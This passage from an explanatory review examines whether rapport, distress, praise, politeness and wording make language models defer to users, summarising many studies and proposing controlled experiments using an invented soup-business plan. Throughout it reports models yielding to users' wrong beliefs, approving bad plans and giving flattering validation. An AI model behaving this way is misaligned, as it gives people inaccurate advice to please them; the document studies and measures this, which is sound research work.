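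The researchers presented each plan in three ways. In one, the user gave all the facts in a single message. In another, the user spread the same facts over several calm messages. In the third, those messages also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. In all three, the user then said they were sure about the plan, asked whether it was a good choice, and finally told the model to say it would be fine.

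An LLM judge scored how strongly each model encouraged the user, from 0 to 100. The average was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the calm conversation and 31.5 for the distressed one. Distress added 12.9 points over the calm conversation, or 13.9 when a different model judged the same replies.

Spreading the facts over several messages added 6.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). Conversation may still have an effect, because the estimate is half as large as the effect of distress and a larger experiment might have found it significant. The researchers call the calm opening messages "rapport turns", but they mainly delivered facts about the plan and lacked emotional expression, so they are closer to a control for conversation length than to a test of friendship.

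The distressed score of 31.5 is still low, so the models continued to discourage most of these plans. Some of the increase may also reflect tone rather than advice. The judge rated eight features from 0 to 4, and two of them were praise and supportive tone. If both rose from 0 to 2 while everything else stayed the same, the overall score would rise by

(2 + 2) / 32 × 100 = 12.5 points

This is almost the whole effect of distress. The published averages combine all eight features, so they do not show how much the warnings changed.

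The distressed messages also contained information that could matter to the decision. In one scenario, an office worker wants to become a full-time writer despite earning about $75 a month from writing. The distressed version adds that the worker is burnt out and can only breathe when writing. The financial details stay the same, but burnout is a reason to consider leaving the job, so a model that became slightly more favourable to the plan would be responding partly to a new fact.

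The effect varied greatly between models. Distress raised the score by 22.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13.2 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8's average score fell by 3.1 points, which was not a significant change. In one conversation, Opus treated the user's exhaustion as a reason to be careful and asked whether they really wanted to move abroad or just to escape their present life.

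Shi and colleagues found some evidence that distress can make models less deferential. They placed expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation before or after factual questions and other test items. Resistance to sycophancy rose in all six model versions they tested, usually by no more than 3 points. Honesty under pressure rose by 5 to 24 points.

Those results come from small models and mostly involve fixed-choice questions or statements that a model can contradict. In such tests, a model can't respond to a sad user by changing the subject or offering comfort instead of a verdict. The contrast with Li's results suggests that distress may affect whether a model volunteers criticism more than whether it gives a false answer when it has to choose.

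There is fairly good evidence that distress can soften open-ended advice, at least from several widely used models, but much weaker evidence that distress matters more than closeness. Neither Li nor Shin included a user who was close to the model but not distressed. In the one study that tested both sadness and closeness, closeness increased ordinary models' acceptance of a wrong belief more than sadness did.

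## The case that wording and length explain the results

In the Nature study, statements of closeness raised the error rate of ordinary models by about 2 points. A sceptic could reply that almost any extra sentence might do the same. Changes in phrasing unrelated to friendship also affect models' answers, and so do long prompts, whatever they contain. On this view, a compliment or a year of chat history affects the verdict on the soup plan only because it changes the text around the plan.

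Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) give an example of this sensitivity in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They asked GPT-4o 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each, beginning with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one opening on one question, and 63 points more often with the other opening on a different question. Across all 198 questions, the differences largely cancelled out.

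These two questions are the extremes, but with 100 runs per opening, chance would rarely produce gaps nearly that large. Someone who had tested only one of them could have concluded that politeness helps a lot or that it does great harm. The insult experiment used only one compliment, so generalizing from it risks the same mistake.

### Polite and rude questions

Studies of politeness have produced conflicting results, which suggests that friendliness doesn't have a simple effect on models. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) compared eight levels of politeness, from "Could you please" down to a command ending in "you scum bag". Rude prompts often led to worse answers, but very polite ones were not reliably better than ordinary ones.

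In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It answered 80.8% correctly when the question began very politely and 84.8% when it began with an insult such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

That gap amounts to two questions out of 50. It was statistically significant over ten runs, but every run used the same questions, so the test is weak evidence about other questions. The neutral version also had no opening line, so the two versions differed in length as well as tone.

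The result did not hold when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4o again in February 2026, for a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*. The model scored 82.2% with the very polite openings and 82.6% with the very rude ones.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested two of the original openings on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using 1,446 questions in six subjects. Only 4 of their 54 comparisons between tones were statistically significant. If tone had no effect, about 54 × 0.05 = 2.7 would be significant by chance. Most of the differences were slightly against rudeness. In three of the four significant comparisons, the models scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher on neutral questions than on rude ones. In the fourth, they scored lower on very polite questions than on neutral ones.

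#### Flattery before an exam question

The 2026 paper by Dobariya and Kumar also tested a flattering tone, which is a much stronger rapport cue than "please". For example, the user told the model that it was the smartest one they had known and was never wrong, then asked one of 570 exam questions. The flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by about 10 points.

The flattering openings ran to three sentences, while the neutral version again had no opening. In a follow-up, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) used openings of 18 to 25 words for every tone and told the models to reason step by step. The table shows the change in accuracy from the neutral to the flattering version in each study, in percentage points.

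| Model | Flattery against no opening | Openings of similar length, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | −4.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −10.4 | −1.4 |

The large effects nearly vanished in the second study, as the sceptical view would predict. But that study changed the flattering words, the neutral words, the length and the style of answer at once, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

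Tone had a larger effect on how much the models wrote. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used about 59% more tokens after flattery than after the neutral opening. This matters for tests of open-ended advice because a longer reply has more room for both praise and warnings, so an LLM judge may score it differently. However, the neutral opening included a request for "the single letter" of the correct option, and the rude one included an instruction not to add extra text. Some of the difference in length may therefore come from these instructions rather than from tone.

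#### A polite history and a rude one

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, varied both the question and the conversation before it. They tested five models with no history, a polite history or an impolite one, and scored each reply's quality from 0 to 1 by averaging eight features, such as clarity and readability.

In English, all five models scored highest after a polite history, but two of them scored nearly as high after an impolite one. GPT-4o mini scored 0.575 with no history, 0.620 after a polite history and 0.611 after an impolite one, so the impolite history produced 80% of the improvement that the polite one did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed almost the same pattern. Comparing only a polite history with no history would have made the whole gain look like an effect of politeness.

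Tone still made some difference, because the other three models did worse after an impolite history than after none. But in Spanish, three of the five models scored highest after an impolite history.

### Why accuracy does not measure deference

None of these tone studies shows whether models agree more with friendly users. A wrong answer to an exam question is not deference if the user never suggested an answer, and the same is true of most of the warm models' extra errors. A model could also answer every exam question correctly after a compliment and still approve the soup plan to please the seller.

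To test deference, the researchers would have to add a wrong suggestion from the user and subtract the general loss of accuracy, as with the warm models.

The tone studies do show that the effect of a friendly phrase can change with the model, the language, the exact wording and even the month of the test.

### Eight versions of one situation

*SyPS* measures how wording affects sycophancy. It uses three sets of prompts from the ELEPHANT benchmark: requests for advice, AITA posts in which readers had blamed the poster, and statements that rest on unsupported assumptions. It tests eight versions of each prompt on nine open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

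One version is neutral. In the others, the user sounds certain, sounds unsure, asks for reassurance, mentions that other people agree, expresses distress, mentions that some people disagree, or asks the model to "make your own independent judgment rather than following my perspective". Each answer counts as either sycophantic (1) or not (0). The sensitivity score for an item is the share of pairs of versions in which the two answers differ:

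sensitivity = number of pairs with different answers / 28

The divisor is 28 because eight versions form 8 × 7 / 2 pairs. Suppose a model calls the soup plan ready for the bank in three versions and not ready in the other five. Then 3 × 5 = 15 pairs differ, and the score is 15/28, or about 0.54. If only one answer differed from the other seven, the score would be 7/28 = 0.25. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models, averaged 0.234 on the unsupported statements, which is close to the score it would get if one answer in eight differed every time.

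The score alone cannot show whether the sceptic is right. A model that approved the plan in five versions and rejected it in three would also score 0.54, because the formula ignores direction. A model that answered by tossing a coin would average 0.5, even though the user had no effect on its answers.

The researchers therefore also measured how much each cue changed sycophancy from the neutral version. For three of the cues, they repeated the test on a subset of items with two paraphrases. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

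| Cue | Statements, original wording | Statements, paraphrases | AITA, original wording | AITA, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +22.4 | +19.8 | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Expresses distress | −0.8 | +1.4 | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Asks for independent judgement | −19.6 | −18.2 | −4.2 | −2.9 |

Requests for reassurance had a large effect that barely changed with the wording, so it is hard to attribute to one particular phrase. Distress had a smaller effect on the AITA posts and almost none on the statements, where even its direction depended on the wording. Asking for independent judgement helped a lot with the statements but only slightly with the AITA posts.

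The reassurance cue is also very blunt. In the AITA version, the user says they need to hear that they are not in the wrong, which comes close to dictating the answer. Some of the 15 points may come from the model simply complying with that request.

The main limitation for the question of rapport is that no version varies the user's relationship with the model. The user never thanks or praises the model, claims to be close to it or mentions an earlier conversation. The results show that some social cues reliably move models in one direction, but we can't tell from them whether friendship is one of those cues.

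### One word at the end of a sentence

A much smaller change can move answers even further. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The models could reply only "yes" or "no". Parikh asked about both options in every pair so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out.

The user either asked a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") or made a statement with a short tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?" or "Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). Changing "right" to "maybe" raised agreement by 27 points on average, with increases in 103 of the 106 models. Praise raised compliance, a different measure, by 21 points in the insult experiment and by 7 in the PNAS study. The comparison shows that a matched control needs careful wording.

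Because of the word "maybe", a model could read the question as asking whether Luna might be the better choice, and could reasonably answer "yes" for both names. Parikh reduced this problem by asking whether the user should go with Luna, and the gap was still 21 points.

The effect of "right?" depended on which neutral question Parikh compared it with. The table shows the average rate of agreement.

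| Neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names listed | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Adding "Right?" lowered agreement by 17 points compared with the last neutral question, but by only about 1 point compared with a neutral question that listed both names. For a single model, even the direction of the effect could change. Mistral Small 3.2 agreed 18 points more with the tag than with the question listing both names, but 11 points less than with the question of whether to go with one of them. An experiment on rapport has the same problem, because Δ also depends on how the neutral condition is worded. The controls in the insult experiment varied even more than these neutral questions.

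The age of the model also mattered. Compared with the first neutral question, "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. In Claude models, the effect went from a 7-point rise in Claude 3 Haiku to a 39-point fall in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of the studies of praise and politeness used models from 2024 and 2025, so their results may not apply to current ones.

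Some of the agreement in older models was only a tendency to answer "yes". When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, the effect of "right?" on a model called MythoMax fell from 32 points to 4. The resistance in newer models remained after this change.

Newer models seem to resist a particular way of fishing for agreement, but still go along with the same preference when it is worded differently. When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", which makes the preference just as clear, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

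### Whether the changes have a direction

The best reply to the sceptic is that random sensitivity to wording should shift answers in both directions. Adding "please" helped GPT-4o with some science questions and hurt it with others, and the effects cancelled out. If a compliment had only this kind of random effect, the model would approve some bad plans it would otherwise have rejected and reject others it would otherwise have approved. Random sensitivity therefore doesn't explain a consistent shift towards agreeing with the user.

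This can be written as a sum. Let the measured effect of one wording of a cue be

measured effect = effect of the cue + quirk of the wording

Each wording has its own quirks, which tend to cancel out when results are averaged over many wordings. If these quirks typically shift the result by 20 points in either direction, a test with a single compliment can't detect a true effect of 10 points. With 30 independent wordings, the typical error of the average falls to 20/√30, or about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point effect. Averaging does not remove the effect of anything that all the wordings share, such as extra length or a mention of the model.

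*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of the kind of pressure a user applies with the effect of its wording. Five models answered questions about images such as clock faces and pathology slides while the user pushed a wrong answer in one of five ways. The user asserted it, presented it as a belief, expressed confidence in it, claimed authority, or said that others agreed. The researchers also wrote three more paraphrases of each kind of pressure and tested them on part of the data. In log-odds, differences between kinds of pressure were 2.1 times as large as differences between paraphrases of the same kind.

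So the kind of pressure mattered more than the exact wording. A plain assertion of the wrong answer remained the most effective kind when the wording changed, but the ranking of the weaker kinds shifted. None of the five kinds involved friendliness or a shared past.

#### When noise has a direction

The reply has a weakness, because random changes do not always cancel out. Suppose some irrelevant phrase turns one answer in ten into a coin toss. If a model defers 2% of the time, its new rate is

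0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

A phrase that only adds noise to a model's answers pulls its rate of deference towards the middle. Such a phrase could lower a rate of 90% to 86%, but it would raise a very low rate. A rise from a very low starting point is therefore weak evidence of a social effect. Experiments on compliance often start low because they use requests that models usually refuse.

The way questions are selected can cause a similar problem. Many studies, including that of Islam and colleagues, keep only questions that a model first answered correctly, so its later answers can only stay right or become wrong. On a yes-or-no question, any wrong answer matches the user's wrong suggestion, so a model that is merely inconsistent looks deferential. Asking the question again without any pressure would show how often this happens. The comparison between kinds of pressure is more reliable,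 since all of them used the same selected questions.

Random answering cannot explain Parikh's result for a stated preference, because agreement rose 24 points, from 48% to about 72%, and random answers would not have taken it past 50%. The effect of praise in the insult experiment is less clear. Compliance rose to just under 50%, and random answering would also have pushed it toward 50%, although the matched control makes this unlikely to explain the whole rise.

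#### What this means for rapport

The argument from direction works well for cues that reveal what the user wants to hear. Requests for reassurance, stated preferences and wrong suggestions all move models towards the user, and the effect of requests for reassurance persists when they are paraphrased. But not every social cue has this effect, since models resist "right?".

There is less evidence for rapport. Geng's team tested roughly 30 rapport openings, which is the best answer to the objection about wording, and the openings moved one model well past 50%, further than noise would. But the team tested how models choose between harmless instructions, not how they make judgements.

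The Nature study did test whether statements of closeness make models defer more to the user's beliefs. But it used only five such statements and found a small effect, so a quirk of wording could account for much of it.

Results from long histories are even harder to defend against the sceptic. Unrelated chat made three of Jain's models more agreeable and one less so, the mixed pattern that ordinary sensitivity to context would produce. Models may also gradually drift towards agreement over a long conversation, whether or not it is friendly. To answer the sceptic, researchers would need to pair many different friendly histories with equally long unfriendly or neutral ones, and ask a question on which the model could side with the user or against them.

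## Separating the relationship from content, length, emotion and tone

To show that a relationship affects a model's verdict, an experiment has to change how friendly the user is, or how long they have known the model, and keep everything else the same. The table shows how close the main experiments come to this.

| Study | What it varied | What it held fixed | What else could explain the result |
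|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues, PNAS study | Praise for the model's explanations | The request, and roughly its length and tone | Acquaintance, because the control user mentions earlier discussions |
| Geng and colleagues | A rapport opening or nonsense text | Both instructions, and rough length | Emphasis on one instruction |
| Bito and colleagues | Lasting or temporary colleagues | The vote and the model's own preference | Expected future contact |
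| Jain and colleagues | Real history, memory profile or unrelated chat | The new question, and length for the unrelated chat | Facts about the user, and the instruction to use them |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Statements of closeness, sadness and so on | The factual question | The wording of only five statements of closeness |
| *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* | The user's emotion | The post | Any personal detail at all |
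| Shin and colleagues | Distressed or calm messages | The facts of the plan | New facts in the distressed messages |
| *SyPS* | Seven social cues | The situation | Nothing about rapport, because no cue concerns the relationship |

None of these experiments varies only the relationship and then scores a verdict. An experiment on the soup plan could, but it would need more careful controls.

### Building a fair comparison

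A friendly conversation history needs a neutral control of the same length on the same topics. If the friendly user spends twenty turns on cooking and the weekend, the neutral user should ask about the same recipes and mention the same weekend, but without the jokes, thanks and compliments. Neutral remarks, such as comments on pan sizes, can make up the missing length. The number of turns also has to match, because *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, found more sycophancy in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones.

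A friendly user also gets warmer replies from the model. These may be part of how rapport works, so researchers shouldn't simply remove them. They could run the experiment once with live replies and once with identical scripted replies in both histories. If the effect appears only with live replies, it probably depends on what the model said.

Researchers need to compare praise for the model with equally warm praise for something else, such as the bakery downstairs. If the model also judges the soup plan more favorably after the user praises the bakery, the effect comes from cheerful language rather than the relationship.

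The friendly and neutral users also have to reveal the same opinion. A friendly user may seem to be hoping for a yes, so both users should say outright that they think the plan is ready. Researchers can check this control by asking the model, in a separate copy of each conversation, which answer the user hopes to hear. If its guesses differ between the two versions, the control has failed.

Researchers can also vary contact and knowledge separately over a longer period. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how close people come to feel to a chatbot, randomly assigned participants to a control chatbot, a chatbot with a memory, or a chatbot given their survey answers. The same design would suit a study of deference, because control participants talk to a chatbot that doesn't accumulate knowledge of them, and the survey supplies knowledge that did not come from conversation.

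Finally, a statement of acquaintance needs a neutral personal fact as a control. "We have been talking for a year" could be paired with "I have lived in this flat for a year". Both sentences are personal and mention a year, but only the first is about the model.

### Why some users should be right

Most tests of deference include only users who are wrong. Suppose instead that half the users bring the plan that loses a dollar on every bowl, and half bring a sound plan in which each bowl sells for $8 and costs $5 to make. All of them say their plan is ready for the bank. The table gives three invented sets of results, each showing how often the model agrees without a compliment and with one.

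| What the compliment does | User is wrong | User is right | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises agreement with everybody | 30% → 40% | 80% → 90% | 75% → 75% |
| Raises agreement only with users who are wrong | 30% → 40% | 80% → 80% | 75% → 70% |
| Makes half the answers random | 30% → 40% | 80% → 65% | 75% → 62.5% |

An experiment with only the bad plan would find the same 10-point rise in every row. If agreement rises for everybody, the model still approves good plans 50 points more often than bad ones, but it is more lenient with all users. If agreement rises only for users who are wrong, the model has become worse at telling good plans from bad, possibly because it has started to withhold bad news, which only users with bad plans would notice. The last row shows no deference.

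The middle pattern can also be misleading. If the model already approved 99% of the sound plans, it would have almost no room to agree more with users who were right. The sound plans should therefore include some that the model often fails to approve.

The rise for everybody is also ambiguous because the model might just be saying yes more often. Adding users who think their plan is *not* ready would distinguish this from deference. A model that had only become more positive would approve these users' plans more often too, whereas a more deferential one would approve them less often.

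### Crossing praise with acquaintance

A long friendship usually involves both compliments and familiarity. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, can separate their effects. Sun and Wang used this design to vary whether a model was complimentary and whether it adapted to the user's opinion, though they measured the user's trust rather than the model's deference. In the soup plan example, the user could praise either the model or the bakery, and could have spent a year either talking to the model or living in the flat. The plan and the user's stated opinion would stay the same in all four versions.

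Here are some invented rates at which the model approves the bad plan.

| | Praises the bakery | Praises the model |
|---|---|---|
| A year in the flat | 30% | 35% |
| A year of talking to the model | 24% | 29% |

In this example, praise raises approval by 5 points and acquaintance lowers it by 6, as politeness theory would predict if familiarity made the model blunter. Someone who compared only old friends who praise the model with strangers who don't would find approval rates of 29% and 30%, and might conclude that the relationship made no difference.

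The four explanations predict different results:

- If friendliness itself moves the model, praise for the model should raise approval more than praise for the bakery.
- If shared history works through information, neither factor should matter much, because every user has already stated the same opinion.
- If distress or a warm persona is responsible, cheerful users should have little effect when the model's earlier replies are scripted and plain. An effect might return when the model writes its own warm replies.
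- If wording explains the results, the effect should change size and direction from one compliment to the next.

Both explanations can be true. A model might respond to praise and also to its own warm replies. The scripted version would then shrink the effect without removing it.

The experiment should also include a version in which the acquaintance consists of actual conversation, because a stated year of acquaintance and twenty real turns of conversation could have very different effects. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) offers a useful design for this comparison, although it studied how AI agents divide points among themselves. It tested a group label separately from a history of 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 earlier rounds. Favouritism grew steadily with the number of rounds, while the effect of the label alone, measured without any history, stayed flat. Three models split the points about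 evenly however much history they were given.

A similar series for the soup plan would show whether deference increases with the number of friendly turns. Each friendly history would again need a neutral history of the same length for comparison.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in approval from 30% to 35%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual formula gives the number of independent answers in each arm, meaning the answers with praise for the model or the answers without it:

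n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect half as large, 2.5 points, would require about four times as many answers.

The factorial design is efficient because every answer counts towards both comparisons. About 685 answers in each of the four cells, or 2,740 in total, give 1,370 with praise for the model and 1,370 without, as well as 1,370 at each level of acquaintance.

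It takes more answers to find out whether praise works differently when it comes from an old acquaintance, whose flattery might look less like a tactic than a stranger's. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two effects of praise would take about 2,740 answers per cell, or roughly 11,000 in total. Jain and colleagues had 38 histories and ten questions, which makes 380 combinations per model, so they could easily have missed a 5-point change.

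#### Using the same plan twice

Pairing can reduce these numbers a lot. If each plan goes through both conditions, differences in how good the plans are cancel out, and only changes in the verdict matter. Let b be the share of plans that gain approval when the user praises the model, c the share that lose it, and d = b − c. The number of pairs is then about

7.84 × (b + c − d²) / d²

If 10% of plans gain approval and 5% lose it, the net rise is again 5 points, but the experiment needs only about 460 plans. Each plan goes through both conditions once, for a total of 920 answers instead of 2,740. The size of this reduction depends on how consistent the model is. If its two answers to the same plan were no more alike than its answers to two different plans, the formula would give 1,370 pairs, and pairing would not reduce the number of answers.

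#### Running the same plan many times

Running 20 plans 70 times each per condition would also give 1,400 answers per arm, but those answers would not be independent. A model that responds unfavorably to the soup plan in one run will probably do so in most of the 70, and a compliment may affect answers about soup plans more than answers about plans for a bicycle shop.

Suppose the effect of praise varies between plans with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 plans, the standard error of the average effect is at least 15/√20, or about 3.4 points, even with unlimited runs of each plan. Detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power requires a standard error of about 5/2.8 = 1.8 points, which takes at least 71 plans. Extra runs make each plan's result more precise, but they can't show what would happen with other plans.

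The same applies to compliments, since seventy plans that all follow one sentence of praise test only that sentence. Researchers can allow for this with a mixed model, a statistical model that includes variation between plans, compliments and AI systems. *Why LLMs Give In* used a mixed model to account for variation across questions and AI systems in an experiment that varied the number of turns, the user's evidence and the user's role, from layperson to physician.

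### Telling warmth from agreement

The simplest way to score the answer is to make the model end with "ready" or "not ready". This removes the need for a judge, but it also prevents the evasive replies that distressed users often received. An experiment should therefore also collect open replies and have a judge decide what they imply about the plan.

An LLM judge may mistake a kind manner for agreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Reddit comments that told posters they were in the wrong. A model rewrote the comments to be more receptive, which means acknowledging the other person's perspective and stressing common ground while still disagreeing. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewritten comments scored much higher on a combination of four common measures of social sycophancy, three of them from ELEPHANT.

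A compliment that only made a model's replies more receptive would therefore look like deference on these measures. In an experiment with 200 people, participants expected the poster to be more likely to listen to the receptive versions, which is some evidence against defending the measures on the grounds that gentle wording makes a verdict easier to miss. But the participants were predicting other people's reactions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the criticism the posters would have taken in.

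#### What people and models notice

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to be careful with LLM judges. People rated conversations between a user and a chatbot, and their ratings fell into three groups: *uncritical agreement* (supporting the user's view without questioning it), *obsequiousness* (flattery and eagerness to please) and *excitement* (enthusiasm about the conversation).

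The researchers used chatbots instructed to be either agreeable and flattering or challenging. The table shows how far apart each group of raters placed the two kinds on a five-point scale.

| Raters | Gap in uncritical agreement | Gap in excitement | Excitement gap as a share of agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first sample | 1.76 | 0.42 | 24% |
| People, second sample | 1.19 | 0.40 | 34% |
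| GPT-4 | 2.55 | 2.16 | 85% |
| Claude | 2.45 | 2.21 | 90% |
| Gemini | 2.24 | 1.85 | 83% |

People rated the agreeable chatbot as much more agreeable but only slightly more excited. The models rated it much higher on both. Rehani and colleagues take the large gaps as evidence that models can apply the scale as sensitively as people can. But the models' ratings may all reflect a single overall impression of the chatbot. If so, a warm reply that still rejected the soup plan might get too high a score for agreement.

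The study can't settle this, because the agreeable chatbots were also more flattering. The models also rated all 838 conversations, while the people rated smaller selections of them. A direct test would have a judge rate warm replies that reject the plan and cold replies that approve it.

People don't perfectly separate warmth from sycophancy either. In both samples, those who saw more uncritical agreement also tended to see more empathy, with a correlation of 0.34. But ratings of warmth and sycophancy don't always rise together. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies that ranged from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Perceived sycophancy increased with the intended level. Critical replies seemed the least warm, but warmth stopped rising at the higher levels, except in conflicts about personal relationships, where it rose again at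 the highest level.

#### Scoring empathy and yielding separately

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives each conversation two scores, one for whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and one for whether it accurately acknowledges the user's feelings and respects their choices. In the paper's running example, a team lead who is frustrated by a colleague's missed deadline suspects that the delay was deliberate and wants help with a complaint. A model yields if it accepts the suspicion without evidence. It fails on empathy if it edits the complaint and ignores the frustration.

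To score yielding, the judge finds the strongest sentence in the user's favour and checks how the reply would change without it. The failure is minor if the recommendation would stay the same, and serious if the user would come away with a different message. The judge scores empathy in a similar way, by checking whether the reply would still address this particular person without its warm words. On a held-out set, the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.63 for yielding and 0.66 for empathy, where 1 is perfect agreement.

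The researchers tested eight models in 500 scenarios, with another model playing a user who adapted to the replies over ten turns. Under an ordinary prompt, the models yielded in 26.2% to 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios. Seven of the eight failed in at most 5.5% of the empathy scenarios.

When the system prompt told the models to put accuracy first, yielding fell in all eight models, but failures of empathy rose. Gemini 3.8 Flash's yielding rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its rate of empathy failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, reduced its yielding to 24.9% without increasing its empathy failures. The researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

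These results show that a model can become less deferential with or without becoming colder. An experiment on rapport should therefore report both scores. If praise raised only the empathy score, the soup seller would get a kinder reply with the same advice about the bank.

The rates are a poor guide to everyday use because Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of every scenario and preferred the one in which a particular model had failed. They also did not study relationships that last over many sessions. Their scoring method is more useful here than their averages. Researchers could check any judge using it with pairs like Isley's, which change the tone but keep the same verdict.

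### Answers that change without pressure

Models sometimes change their minds for no apparent reason, and an experiment can mistake this for deference. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, dealt with the problem in about 760,000 tests of eleven models. In each test, a model had already answered a question, such as whether somebody's conduct in a short story was wrong. The user then said something and asked for the answer again. In the control, the researchers deleted the user's remark and kept every other character the same:

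effect = P(answer changes | remark) − P(answer changes | remark deleted)

Subtracting the rate at which a model changes its answers without any remark can make a large difference. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer about 26% of the time with no remark. If it changed 30% of its answers after a friendly remark, only about 4 percentage points would be due to the remark. By the researchers' count, seven of 14 earlier methods had a partial version of this control.

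For rapport, the experiment would need both a version without the compliment and the version that praises the bakery. The difference between the two would show how much any extra sentence matters.

#### Stating an opinion and asking again

Huang and Zhang also found that how far a model shifts depends on how the user disagrees. GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 when the user mildly questioned the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13.1 points in the first case and 21.7 in the second. Across models, how susceptible a model was to opinions was almost unrelated to how susceptible it was to challenges. Rapport might therefore make a model defer more to a friend's opinion without making it more likely to change its answer when the friend asks if it is sure.

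The study also included two insulting challenges, which swayed the models less than the civil ones did. Politeness may therefore make a model somewhat more likely to reconsider. However, the wording of the challenges also mattered, and comparing civil with insulting challenges does not test the effect of friendship.

#### Close calls and obvious mistakes

The choice of questions can affect the result even more than the remark does. The researchers asked each moral question 21 times beforehand to see how settled a model's answer was. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5's answers by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten questions where its answers were least settled. The effect was still 17.5 points on questions where all 21 answers had agreed.

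The researchers should test both clearly bad plans and close calls, and report the results separately. A plan to sell soup for $8 a bowl when each bowl costs $9 is easy to judge, so testing only that plan might miss an effect that would appear with a bowl that costs $7.90 and leaves very little for rent. Testing only close calls might exaggerate how often rapport changes a verdict.

On arithmetic problems with known answers, one model worked through the problem again under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any new working. Both models would look equally deferential if we measured only how often they changed their answers. This is another reason to include users who are right, since a friendly question may sometimes lead a model to find its own mistake.

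### From the laboratory to the product

A well-controlled result from an API might not hold on a consumer website. Klem and Peters compared the two and found that the gap depended on the behaviour. On the website, Claude was 31.2 points more likely to be indirect, and ChatGPT was 29.9 points more likely to accept the user's framing. ChatGPT validated users at about the same rate in both.

Some of this could be a difference in manner, since receptive wording can raise the scores for indirectness and framing. But ChatGPT was also 24.2 points more likely on the website to clear both sides of the same conflict. That figure comes directly from the model's one-word verdicts, so a judge's confusion about tone can't explain it.

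A more sycophantic website doesn't necessarily have a larger Δ. ChatGPT's overall rate on the website was 81.6%, so a rapport cue could raise it by at most 18.4 points. The website's own instructions might also make the model so warm that a user's friendliness adds little. But memory features could carry friendly exchanges into later conversations, giving rapport more chances to affect the model's answers.

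Longer conversations may not follow the same pattern as single messages. Klem and Peters describe an earlier audit by Kirgis and colleagues, who held 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4o's average score for overt praise or sycophancy was higher through the API (1.98) than on the website (1.66), while GPT-5's scores were almost the same on both (0.77 and 0.78). Kirgis and colleagues did not report whether these differences were statistically significant.

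Websites also make controlled experiments harder. Researchers generally can't insert scripted replies into the model's side of the conversation, or delete one sentence and replay the rest. Replies to the same prompt also vary. When Klem and Peters submitted a prompt to a website three times, the judge gave all three replies the same label in only 75.8% of cases. Even so, repeating the analysis with each set of replies led to the same conclusion in 15 of 16 comparisons.

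Researchers could run the full factorial experiment through an API, then test the most important comparison on real websites. For the website test, they could open new accounts with memory switched on and hold twenty friendly turns about cooking in half of them and twenty neutral turns in the other half. The next day, they would start a new conversation in every account and ask whether the soup plan was ready for the bank.

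## Why a model might yield to a familiar user

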